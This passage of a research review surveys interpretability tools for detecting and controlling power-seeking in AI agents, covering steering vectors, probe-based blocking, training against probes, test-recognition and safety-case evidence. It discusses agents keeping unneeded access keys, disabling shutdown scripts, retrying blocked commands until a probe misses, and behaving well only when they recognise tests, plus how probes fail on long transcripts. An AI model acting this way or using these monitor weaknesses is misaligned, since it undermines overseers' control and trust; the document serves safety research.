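This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the mathematics. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions will usually have little effect on any particular trait. In one case, two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions gave similar results, which could also happen if neither had much effect.

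Someone who only wants to stop an agent from taking extra access may be able to use any of several equivalent vectors. The choice matters more to an auditor who wants to conclude that power-seeking caused the behaviour, because the test can't single out one internal cause. Vectors that have the same effect on the tested prompts could also have different effects on others.

Practitioners would save effort if they could predict which concepts they can steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to measure how often an intermediate layer already ranked the right answer first. Across 24 pairs of simple concepts, this accuracy at the best layer strongly predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering worked well for continents but hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even.

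Billa distinguishes concepts that a layer doesn't represent, concepts it represents in a form the output can't use directly, and concepts that already line up with the output. He expects steering with the plain difference of means to work only for the third kind. This would explain how a probe can detect a concept at a layer where steering has no effect. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) likewise found, across 50 behaviours, that the separation between two groups of activations did not predict steering success.

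But all of Billa's tests had single-token answers, such as "Paris". An agent can keep access by adding a key, creating an account or leaving a program running, and no single token stands for all of these.

### What else the push changes

An intervention can also score perfectly on its target while damaging performance on similar tasks. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model on the task of classifying whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model labelled every statement as following, even when the premise was "Alice is married to Bob" and the statement was "Alice is married to Alice".

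Steering appeared to fix this completely when the researchers applied it only to the contradictions. When they then applied it to rules the model already handled, such as inferring from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent. The vector had pushed the model towards answering "contradiction" rather than repairing its reasoning. A check on unrelated trivia questions would have missed the problem, because "contradiction" is never an answer there.

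A test of steering against power-seeking needs the same kind of control. If a steered agent stops adding its own key, researchers should ask it to add a key that the task requires, to check whether it has stopped adding keys altogether. They should also include shutdown tasks in which continuing is correct, because a vector that merely favours the word STOP would look like a success in Davaripour's scenarios.

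Some overlap between wanted and unwanted behaviour is almost unavoidable. If ordinary administration has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing the power-seeking direction lowers the example activation's administration score from 0.86 to about 0.55, a loss of more than a third. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this damage to the usual method's hidden assumption that changes in all other directions are equally harmful. Their method uses the pattern of a model's normal activations to find a less damaging push, and preserved more of the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

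The side effects of steering can be hard to predict. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that these effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first.

Steering vectors can have the side effect of making models comply more often with harmful requests. A developer who steers an agent to be less ambitious could therefore also make it more willing to help a malicious user. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) traces this side effect to a component of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect. Removing that component restored much of the lost safety.

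There is also a limit to how strongly a developer can steer a model. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that as steering strength increases, a trait becomes more pronounced, then less so. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) concludes that the usable range of strengths depends on the behaviour, direction, layer and model, and on how much loss of ability the developer will accept.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that traits became much weaker when the task changed to summarising or writing emails. Combining vectors also made the text less coherent. A vector built from questions about ambition may therefore weaken when applied to an agent, and adding vectors against deception and flattery may make the agent's output less coherent.

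A capable model might also notice that someone is steering it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report steering, and the best did so in 95.5 percent of cases with no false alarms. Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. In Gemma 2 9B, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 39.6 percent of the time after the training, up from 14.1 percent before. This lack of resistance is mildly reassuring for control, but the ability to notice steering complicates tests that use it, because a model could treat the intervention as a sign that it is being tested.

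### Preventing a trait during training

Steering a model at run time leaves the tendency in its parameters, so developers would rather prevent it from forming. Much of the research on prevention concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

Preventive steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. For example, suppose a model scores 0.1 on a direction for ruthlessness but would fit the training data best at 0.5. Ordinary training would change the parameters until the score reached 0.5. If the developer uses the vector to add the missing 0.4, training doesn't need to change the parameters in that respect. When the developer stops adding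 the vector after training, the score returns to 0.1.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that interventions of this kind also reduce a model's ability to learn the narrow behaviour in the data, which is a drawback when the developer wants that behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the researchers who favoured preventive steering for preserving abilities had not evaluated whether models still refused harmful requests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that the method is not commonly used in production training.

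Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with words. Developers add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't carry it over to ordinary use. *Conditional misalignment* describes a small experiment in which the instructions that prevented misalignment best were also the strongest triggers for it when someone reused them later. Preventive steering might leave a similar trigger if some prompt produced the same shift in the activations.

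Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach, removing directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations throughout training. Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder. The activations have no component along them no matter how the parameters change, so the model gains nothing from learning to use them. The researchers stop removing the directions after training.

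*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Casademunt and colleagues used this method to reduce emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. Each model needed its own autoencoders, and people had to interpret the features. Nobody had shown that the method would work across other model families and sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training earlier as a simpler first defence and adding methods like this one for high-stakes uses.

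It is less clear that either method would prevent power-seeking, because both suit traits that training produces as a by-product. If an agent earns more reward by taking extra access, the reward encourages that behaviour directly. Training could then produce the behaviour in another way even if one direction were removed. Fixing the reward seems more promising where developers can identify the flaw.

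### Training on internal signals

A more direct approach is to penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects the trait. Amodei advises against this because interpretability is valuable as an independent check. If training lowers the probe's score, the developer can't tell from that score whether the model has lost the trait or the probe has stopped detecting it.

Preventive steering avoids part of this problem because it never rewards a low probe score. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to separate the trait from what the probe measures, but the developer still needs the right direction.

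The strongest results in favour of training on probes come from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests or answer honestly, using probes as the only training signal and refitting them as the model changed. The models behaved better without becoming less useful, and a linear probe could still detect the targeted property afterwards. The researchers present this as evidence against the view that developers should never train on interpretability signals.

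*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when training could change the scored activations directly through the probe, behaviour improved but the original probe no longer measured harmfulness reliably. The researchers applied the penalty at layer 19, but original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards. A developer who trained on one probe and kept another at a different layer as a check could therefore end up with two unreliable probes.

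The researchers avoided this by computing the reward with a frozen copy of the original model. The original probe kept working, even though the direction for harmfulness in one model still rotated by about 50 degrees. So how the signal enters training probably matters, as well as whether it does.

The training method seems to matter too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that training on pairs of better and worse answers preserved a probe's ability to detect toxic text, while direct fine-tuning did not. In both cases, newly trained probes recovered high accuracy.

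That recovery is less useful for power-seeking than for toxicity, because a new probe needs labelled examples from the changed model. Anyone can label a toxic reply by reading it, but they can't identify a hidden plan to keep access that way. Even if the information were still in the activations, the developer would have no dependable way to find it again.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which traits people have in mind. Training on a probe is easiest to defend when behaviour provides a separate check, and hardest for hidden aims, where the most could be lost because the probe may be the only check. Yet *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* predicts that probe-based training will offer the largest advantages in such cases, because training on outputs can't reach what the outputs don't show.

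A milder option is to watch a signal during training without rewarding the model for it. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, researchers have detected emergent misalignment by comparing changes in a model's parameters with a known misalignment direction, but only in models with 7 billion parameters. A developer could use such a warning to choose an earlier version of the model. Even this choice reduces the signal's independence a little, but far less than using the signal to adjust every parameter.

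### Letting a probe trigger a block

Blocking only requires a probe that detects that something is wrong, not a direction that controls behaviour. Ordinary software then stops the request or sends it to a reviewer. This makes blocking the most mature of the interventions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes read the model's activations as it processes a user's prompt and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using another language model to judge each prompt.

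The team chose the alarm threshold by minimising a weighted error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where

- $e_i$ is the error rate on one set of test prompts;
- $w_i$ is the weight of that set: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

Which threshold is better depends on the weights given to false alarms and missed attacks. For example, a high threshold might wrongly flag 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts and miss 40 percent of attacks, while a low one flags 5 percent and misses 10 percent. With a weight of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks, the high threshold has a weighted error of 3.7 percent and the low one 5.5 percent. With equal weights, the errors are 20 and 7.5 percent. A company that uses a probe against power-seeking would have to decide how many interrupted tasks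 it would accept to stop one serious act.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage barely affects the result. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99. The team selected a probe that instead takes the highest weighted average over any 10 neighbouring tokens.

| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
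|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Relying on the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. One variant flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. A power-seeking probe would face the same problem, because an agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens.

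The best arrangement allowed prompts with low probe scores, flagged those with high scores and had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the rest. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do little against attackers who adapt to them.

These results show that a company can run probes at scale, but these probes have an easier task than a power-seeking detector would. They classify the user's request, and cybersecurity experts labelled many of the examples. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's own output to future work.

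The response to an alarm should depend on what the agent is about to do. If it is about to create an unnecessary login key, it could often continue, because someone can delete the key after a review. If it is about to publish code or disable its own shutdown script, the system should hold the command until someone has checked it.

Blocking one command does not change the agent's goal, so the agent may try again. If a probe missed 8.6 percent of attempts, as the selected probe did on short attacks, an agent that made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Ending the session at the first alarm would prevent this in most cases, but every false alarm would then end the user's task before it was finished.

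## What would have to be shown before these methods could be relied on

A developer who lets a probe block an agent's commands needs to know how often it will miss one it should block, and an auditor who tells a board that a model does not seek power needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong. Both error rates concern rare events, so estimating them well takes a great many tests.

### How much a clean record proves

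Suppose an agent seeks power in a fraction $p$ of its tasks. If the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests with no failures, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, and a single failure among them would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in a million.

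The tests have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. A company that runs 100 staged scenarios 30,000 times each has three million runs, but it has mostly learned how the model behaves in those 100 scenarios. If the question is what share of all scenarios would lead the model to seek power, $n$ is closer to 100 and the bound is about 3 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors. Confirming the false positive rate of one in 10,500 from the earlier example takes about 31,500 harmless transcripts without a false alarm, which a large company could manage. Misses are harder to measure because that requires real cases of power-seeking. To show that a probe catches at least 95 percent of them, a developer needs 59 cases, and the probe has to catch every one. For 99.9 percent, the figure Nanda tentatively attaches to high reliability, the developer needs about 3,000.

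### Tests that the model recognises

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests represent real use. If a model recognises a test, the result mainly shows how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of the three million tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound becomes one in 10,000, which is a hundred times weaker.

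The problem could easily be worse than that, because the tests that offer the best chance at power are probably also the most contrived. The 30,000 tests that the model treated as real may therefore be ones that offered it no power. Running more tests of the same kind would then hardly help.

An auditor could use internal readings to keep only the tests that the model did not recognise, and compute the bound from those. But the readings would have to be very accurate. If they miss recognition in 10 percent of the 2.97 million recognised tests, the auditor keeps 297,000 of these along with the 30,000 unrecognised ones, and the model would have recognised about 91 percent of the tests kept.

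The alternative is to make models recognize tests less often. Anthropic has done this by steering, which changes the model under test. AISI's research agenda, *Interpretability*, calls for methods that rewrite the text of a test until the model's internal signal for evaluation awareness falls. This would leave the model as it will be released, and the rewrites might show which details let the model recognize the test. But a rewrite could lower the signal without changing whether the model believes it is being tested, so researchers would have to check the result with a second measure.

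A more ambitious problem in AISI's agenda, called eliciting bad contexts, is to determine whether a model's internals hold enough information to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. A method that did this could replace millions of random tests with a search for the worst situations. Before anyone could trust a search that found nothing, the method would have to find the bad contexts in models where they are already known.

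### Test cases that nobody planted

Researchers would need a source for the 59 genuine cases. Auditing games use models with flaws that researchers planted. One such model went through reinforcement learning for secrecy, and AISI asks whether this training makes internal methods more effective as a side effect. If it does, results on models trained this way overstate how well the methods work on ordinary models.

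The Claude models that Anthropic compared after the 2026 incidents are better test cases, because they differed widely in how often they did serious harm even though nobody had planted an aim in them. A developer could choose a power-seeking probe, set its alarm threshold in advance, and run it unchanged on a series of models doing ordinary work. It would then publish the probe's ranking of the models before running the staged exercises. With five models there are 120 possible orders, so the ranking would match the exercise results perfectly by luck less than 1 percent of the time.

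Even if the probe's ranking of models matched a ranking by how many systems they break into, capability might explain the match, since more capable models may score higher on the probe and also break into more systems. The probe's ranking would therefore have to predict break-ins better than a ranking by capability alone. If it did so across several training runs and at more than one company, that would largely close this gap for comparing models.

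Showing that the probe catches individual acts of power-seeking would take longer. If such acts occurred in 1 percent of agent tasks, collecting 59 cases would take about 5,900 tasks, and people would have to agree on which of the flagged acts were power-seeking.

### Checking a claim about intent

That agreement is difficult because it depends on what the agent was trying to do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to avoid arguing about labels. They define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

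By this standard, a claim about intent should be judged by the predictions it supports. For example, an auditor could read the activations of agents that have just added a login key and judge whether each was copying a recipe, preparing for a later task or keeping its options open. Someone else would then replay the runs with the changes described earlier, which should distinguish between these explanations. The method would pass if the auditor's predictions were more accurate than those of a colleague who had only the transcript and the written reasoning.

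No such contest seems to have taken place, and it could cover only motives that researchers can bring out in a replay.

AISI lists obstacles that researchers have met in trying to detect lies. Researchers don't know whether they can separate an intent to deceive from the model's representation of what is true. When they look for the model's own belief, they may instead find a signal for what the model thinks the *user* believes. A signal that seems to represent "the agent has access" could likewise represent what the agent expects, what the task allows or what the supervisor thinks.

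One of AISI's proposals is to combine activation monitoring with deliberate questioning. The question specifies the claim being tested, and the model's activations might reveal the answer even if the model lies convincingly. AISI knew of no earlier work on this when it wrote its agenda. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a good start by applying probes to agents' answers about unrequested actions, but the questions covered only what an agent did, not why it did it.

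### How much the tools leave unexplained

A prediction can also fail because the cause lies in a part of the model that the tools don't describe. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance in one layer unexplained. Variance is a rough guide, however, since a small part of an activation can matter a lot. A more useful measure asks how well the model still predicts text when only the explained part is left:

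$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{explained}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where

- $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, meaning its average error in predicting the next token;
- $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss when the explanation's version of a layer replaces the real one;
- $L_{\text{nothing}}$ is the loss when that layer contributes nothing.

With losses of 2, 2.5 and 7, $\Phi$ is 0.9. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports this score for a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds many layers from one shared set of features. The average score was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. (The crosscoder was small, with 1,536 features, so this is not the best anyone could do.)

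Even a score near 1 would not be enough for power-seeking, because $\Phi$ is an average over tokens. Suppose an explanation fails on one token in 10,000, the one where the agent decides to keep a key, and the failure adds 5 to the loss there. The average loss rises by 0.0005, and with the numbers above $\Phi$ falls by 0.0001. An explanation with 99.99 percent coverage could therefore miss the power-seeking decision it was needed to explain.

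Researchers should measure how much of a power-seeking decision an explanation accounts for. They could collect cases where agents take access they don't need, replace the parts of the model's computation that the explanation leaves out with values from unrelated runs, and check whether the agents still make the same choice. If they do, the explained part is enough to produce that choice. Showing that a model won't take unneeded access is harder, because researchers would have to show that no possible value of the unexplained part could lead to it.

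### Explanations that fit equally well

An explanation that covers everything may still have rivals. Different steering vectors can have the same effect, and the same is true of circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts. It outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts are 1:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
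| 1 | The second input |
| 2 and 3 | The first input |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | Always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input. Part 1 alone would give that output, and so would parts 2 and 4 together. These two circuits share no parts, neither works if it loses a part, and they give the same output for every input. If one looked like a plan and the other like a habit, an auditor could report either in good faith.

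Hadad and colleagues can rule out a weaker kind of rival explanation, a circuit that matches the network only on the examples tested. They feed the network and the circuit the same inputs and use verification software to prove that the outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout a region around each example. They did this on image models. It is less clear what the region should be for an agent, because prompts change by whole words.

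When rival explanations make the same predictions in every case, an auditor should claim only what they have in common. For example, if every explanation that fits an agent's behaviour includes a prediction of later access that influences its command, the auditor can assert that link without knowing which direction in the model's activations carries it. A result would be convincing if two teams independently used different methods to study the same decision and then made the same predictions about new prompts and interventions.

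### Keeping up with long agent runs

These checks work only if someone has time to make them. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 10,500 would flag about 46,000 harmless transcripts among the 481 million that Anthropic searched after the 2026 incidents. Each flagged transcript might contain a day of work. AI systems would have to do most of the follow-up.

AISI asks whether the agents that now carry out behavioural audits could become "interpretability agents", which would also diagnose and debug the anomalous behaviour they find. In *AuditBench*, internal tools helped an automated auditor only modestly, and only with some models. The June edition of *Circuits Updates* introduces turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, by Der, Kamath and Thompson. Going by the name, these would need one reading per turn instead of one per token, which would save a lot of computing. But averaging can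 hide a short signal, as it did with the simplest Gemini probes.

Developers would also have to finish interpretability work on a new frontier model before its first release, and Anthropic has warned that this may take longer than the time available. AISI points out that researchers label features largely by looking at the words that activate them, a method that may stop working if models do more of their reasoning without words.

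A fair trial would give an automated system complete, unlabeled runs, such as the one by Mythos 5, mixed with unlabeled harmless runs of similar length and subject. The system would have to find the point where the agent chose its course of action, soon enough to affect a release and with few enough false alarms that people could check them all.

### Letting outsiders look

Outsiders can rarely read the activations of frontier models, so nearly all the evidence about those models' internals comes from their developers. Anyone can test an interpretability method on open models, but that doesn't let them check a claim about Claude or GPT.

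In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators and what protects their independence. The proposal is also meant to answer what access evaluators need, so it would be premature to promise them access to activations.

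An April version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) already lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Reviewing a report is useful, but it is different from repeating a measurement. Outside researchers would have sufficient access if they could choose their own transcripts, run their own probes on the model as released, and publish a result that the company disputes.

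### Proofs built from explanations

A proof about a model can cover every possible input, not just the sample used in tests. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how to derive such a proof from an explanation of how the model works. They trained 151 tiny networks, each with one layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a computer can check every one. But the number of sequences grows so fast with length that checking them all is infeasible for a language model.

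The researchers therefore worked out how the networks do it. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. A proof based on this mechanism can skip most combinations, as long as it assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
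| Split the network into its three paths and check each | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks are right 99.9 percent of the time, so the lower guarantees come from gaps in the explanation. The method is therefore a strict test of explanations as well as of models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to score how accurate and simple mechanistic explanations are, however researchers found them.

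Later work has gone somewhat further. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proved guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of networks trained on a problem from abstract algebra. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the part of a layer that processes each position separately, which Gross and colleagues' networks lacked. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how, in principle, to turn a crosscoder into a proof, so that nobody would have to write a proof by hand for each task.

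That method does not yet give a useful bound for a whole model, even a small one. The trouble is the way errors accumulate from layer to layer:

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

where

- $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest error the proof has to allow for after layer $\ell$;
- $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs;
- $\delta_\ell$ is the new error that the explanation adds at that layer.

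If every layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound on the total error is 0.03 after two layers, about 10 after ten and over 10 million after thirty. The real errors would probably partly cancel, but a proof can't assume this unless we know why it happens. Training the crosscoder so that a single feature dominates each neuron reduced one source of error. With only that feature kept for each neuron, the layer retained about 60 percent of its performance, up from 10 percent.

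Even a tight bound would not be enough, because a proof also needs a formal rule for scoring behaviour and a defined range of inputs, and nobody has such a rule for power-seeking. Someone could write a rule against a single act, such as editing the list of authorised keys when the prompt contains no permission code, but ordinary software can enforce that without any proof about the model. Proofs would start to matter for power-seeking if they gave a useful bound for a whole language model, on a rule that ordinary software could not enforce.

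### Models built to be readable

Developers could also design models to be easier to explain. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five design principles for this, including sparsity and aligning a model's parts with human concepts.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 components and 9 connections.

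Researchers used one of these circuits to correctly predict a model's error. The circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model get the depth wrong. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving ones can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

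Understanding one circuit in a sparse model took roughly a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think it will be infeasible to build frontier models this way. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The sparse model would cover only a narrow subject, such as deception or goal-seeking, and they think it could be valuable for safety cases. So far they have tried bridges on only two punctuation tasks in a four-layer model. A sparse model of power-seeking would also need examples of power-seeking to learn from.

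*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from the company Guide Labs that needs much less computing. The model, Steerling-8B, has an extra layer of concepts just before its output. The score of every possible next token is an exact sum of contributions, some from labelled concepts and the rest from a remainder. To train the model, Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. The layer contains 4 percent of the model's parameters. The company reports that the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

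The sum of concept contributions is exact only for the last step. An agent's reasons for wanting a key would form in the ordinary layers before it, which are as opaque as those in other models. The concept labels also come from what a text is about, so a concept for power would probably respond to histories of coups. An auditor could see that "administrator access" contributed to a command without knowing why it did.

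Neither design has been tested to see whether it helps auditors find unplanted flaws in a model that can do an agent's work. Before either could be relied on, auditors would have to find such flaws more often in the readable model than in an ordinary model of equal ability.

### Internal evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to be enough for such an argument on its own in the near future, but it could support one of the premises. Anthropic already relies on a suitable premise in its assessment of a model it had released to a limited group, where it said it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. Behavioural tests can't fully support that statement, because they are the evidence that deception could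 invalidate.

How much a probe adds to behavioural testing depends on how often it misses power-seeking models. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent chance that a model is disposed to seek power, and the model passes its behavioural tests. A harmless model would always pass, but a power-seeking one would also pass 80 percent of the time because it recognises most of the tests as tests, so the chance falls only to about 8 percent. Then a probe finds nothing. If the probe misses the disposition 40 percent of the time, clears 95 percent of harmless models, and does not depend on whether the model recognised the tests, the chance falls to about 3.6 percent. If it misses 90 percent of the time, the chance stays near 8 percent. Nobody has measured the miss rate on models that came to seek power through ordinary training, so an auditor can't yet estimate it reliably.

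AISI asks for arguments that methods developed on today's models will work on future ones. A safety case would need such arguments whenever a developer reuses an old probe. AISI also asks whether several detectors together outperform a single probe. It says that no method of changing a model's internals while it runs has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its roadmap, includes a goal to use interpretability in a way that produces "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by October 1, 2026. The company had moderate confidence in this part of the goal and high confidence in the other parts. It also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by running its audits on deliberately misaligned models.

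Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included such evidence. It had also tested its arguments on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. The update doesn't measure how much the interpretability evidence added. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. However, this goal was hard to fail because it set no numerical target.

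The roadmap still states that current assessments and monitoring are enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low, though not negligible. However, Anthropic reported that two teams reviewing a similar argument in a pilot safety assessment agreed with its estimate of the overall risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

Anthropic has not yet chosen its next alignment goal. It could commit to reporting how often its interpretability methods detect problems that arose in ordinary training and that its behavioural tests missed, and how often those methods falsely detect the same kinds of problem in harmless models.
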